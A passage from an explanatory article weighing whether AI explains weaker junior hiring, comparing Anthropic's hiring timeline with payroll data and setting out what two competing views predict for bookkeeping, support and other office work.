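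Anthropic's own hiring also makes it less clear that AI replacing juniors explains why young workers fell behind elsewhere. Its core technical teams began discussing only in January 2026 whether they needed fewer juniors, and its job advertisements for juniors fell most clearly after December 2025. In the ADP payroll records, young people in exposed occupations were already 15% behind by July 2025. It would be odd if ordinary banks and consultancies had learned to replace juniors with AI before Anthropic did, though Anthropic was growing so fast that it may have needed juniors for longer than a typical firm. Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, argues that job markets exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT came out, and names cuts after pandemic hiring as one explanation. Employers could also have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the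 work.

### What each view predicts for other occupations

If the hubs are an early sample, the changes at Anthropic should reach other office work, starting roughly with the tasks whose results are easiest to check. Bookkeeping would be among the first to change, because accounts have to balance, followed by customer support, routine contracts and market research. Accountants would spend a growing part of the day supervising AI agents, and firms that use agents heavily would hire fewer trainees than similar firms that don't. If the hubs are unusual, AI would keep spreading through these occupations as a tool for drafting and search, and programmers would remain the only large group whose working day it has transformed.

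| Evidence on office work | Latest result | If the hubs are early | If the hubs are unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users at work whose tasks take a quarter of the time or less | 26% (August 2026) | Rises towards Anthropic's 59% | Stays close to 26% outside software |
| Weekly hours of AI use at work among its users | Flat since late 2024 | Rise quickly as agents spread | Stay flat or rise slowly |
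| Junior hiring at firms that encourage AI, compared with other firms | No detectable difference in Denmark up to the end of 2024 | Falls faster at firms that encourage AI | Still no clear difference |

Of the three results, the Danish one is the weakest evidence against the idea that the hubs are an early sample, because its records stop a year before Anthropic's own hiring changed. Repeating the study with records from 2026 and 2027 would be a much fairer test. New casual users can also pull down the share in the first row, so researchers would have to follow the same workers from year to year.

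Both views allow for exceptions. People who think the hubs are unusual can still expect bookkeepers to follow programmers, because bookkeeping is also digital and easy to check, while those who think the hubs are early can accept that courts and schools will take longer. Neither view expects agents to change most of what nurses and electricians do by 2030, so those jobs won't help settle the question by then.
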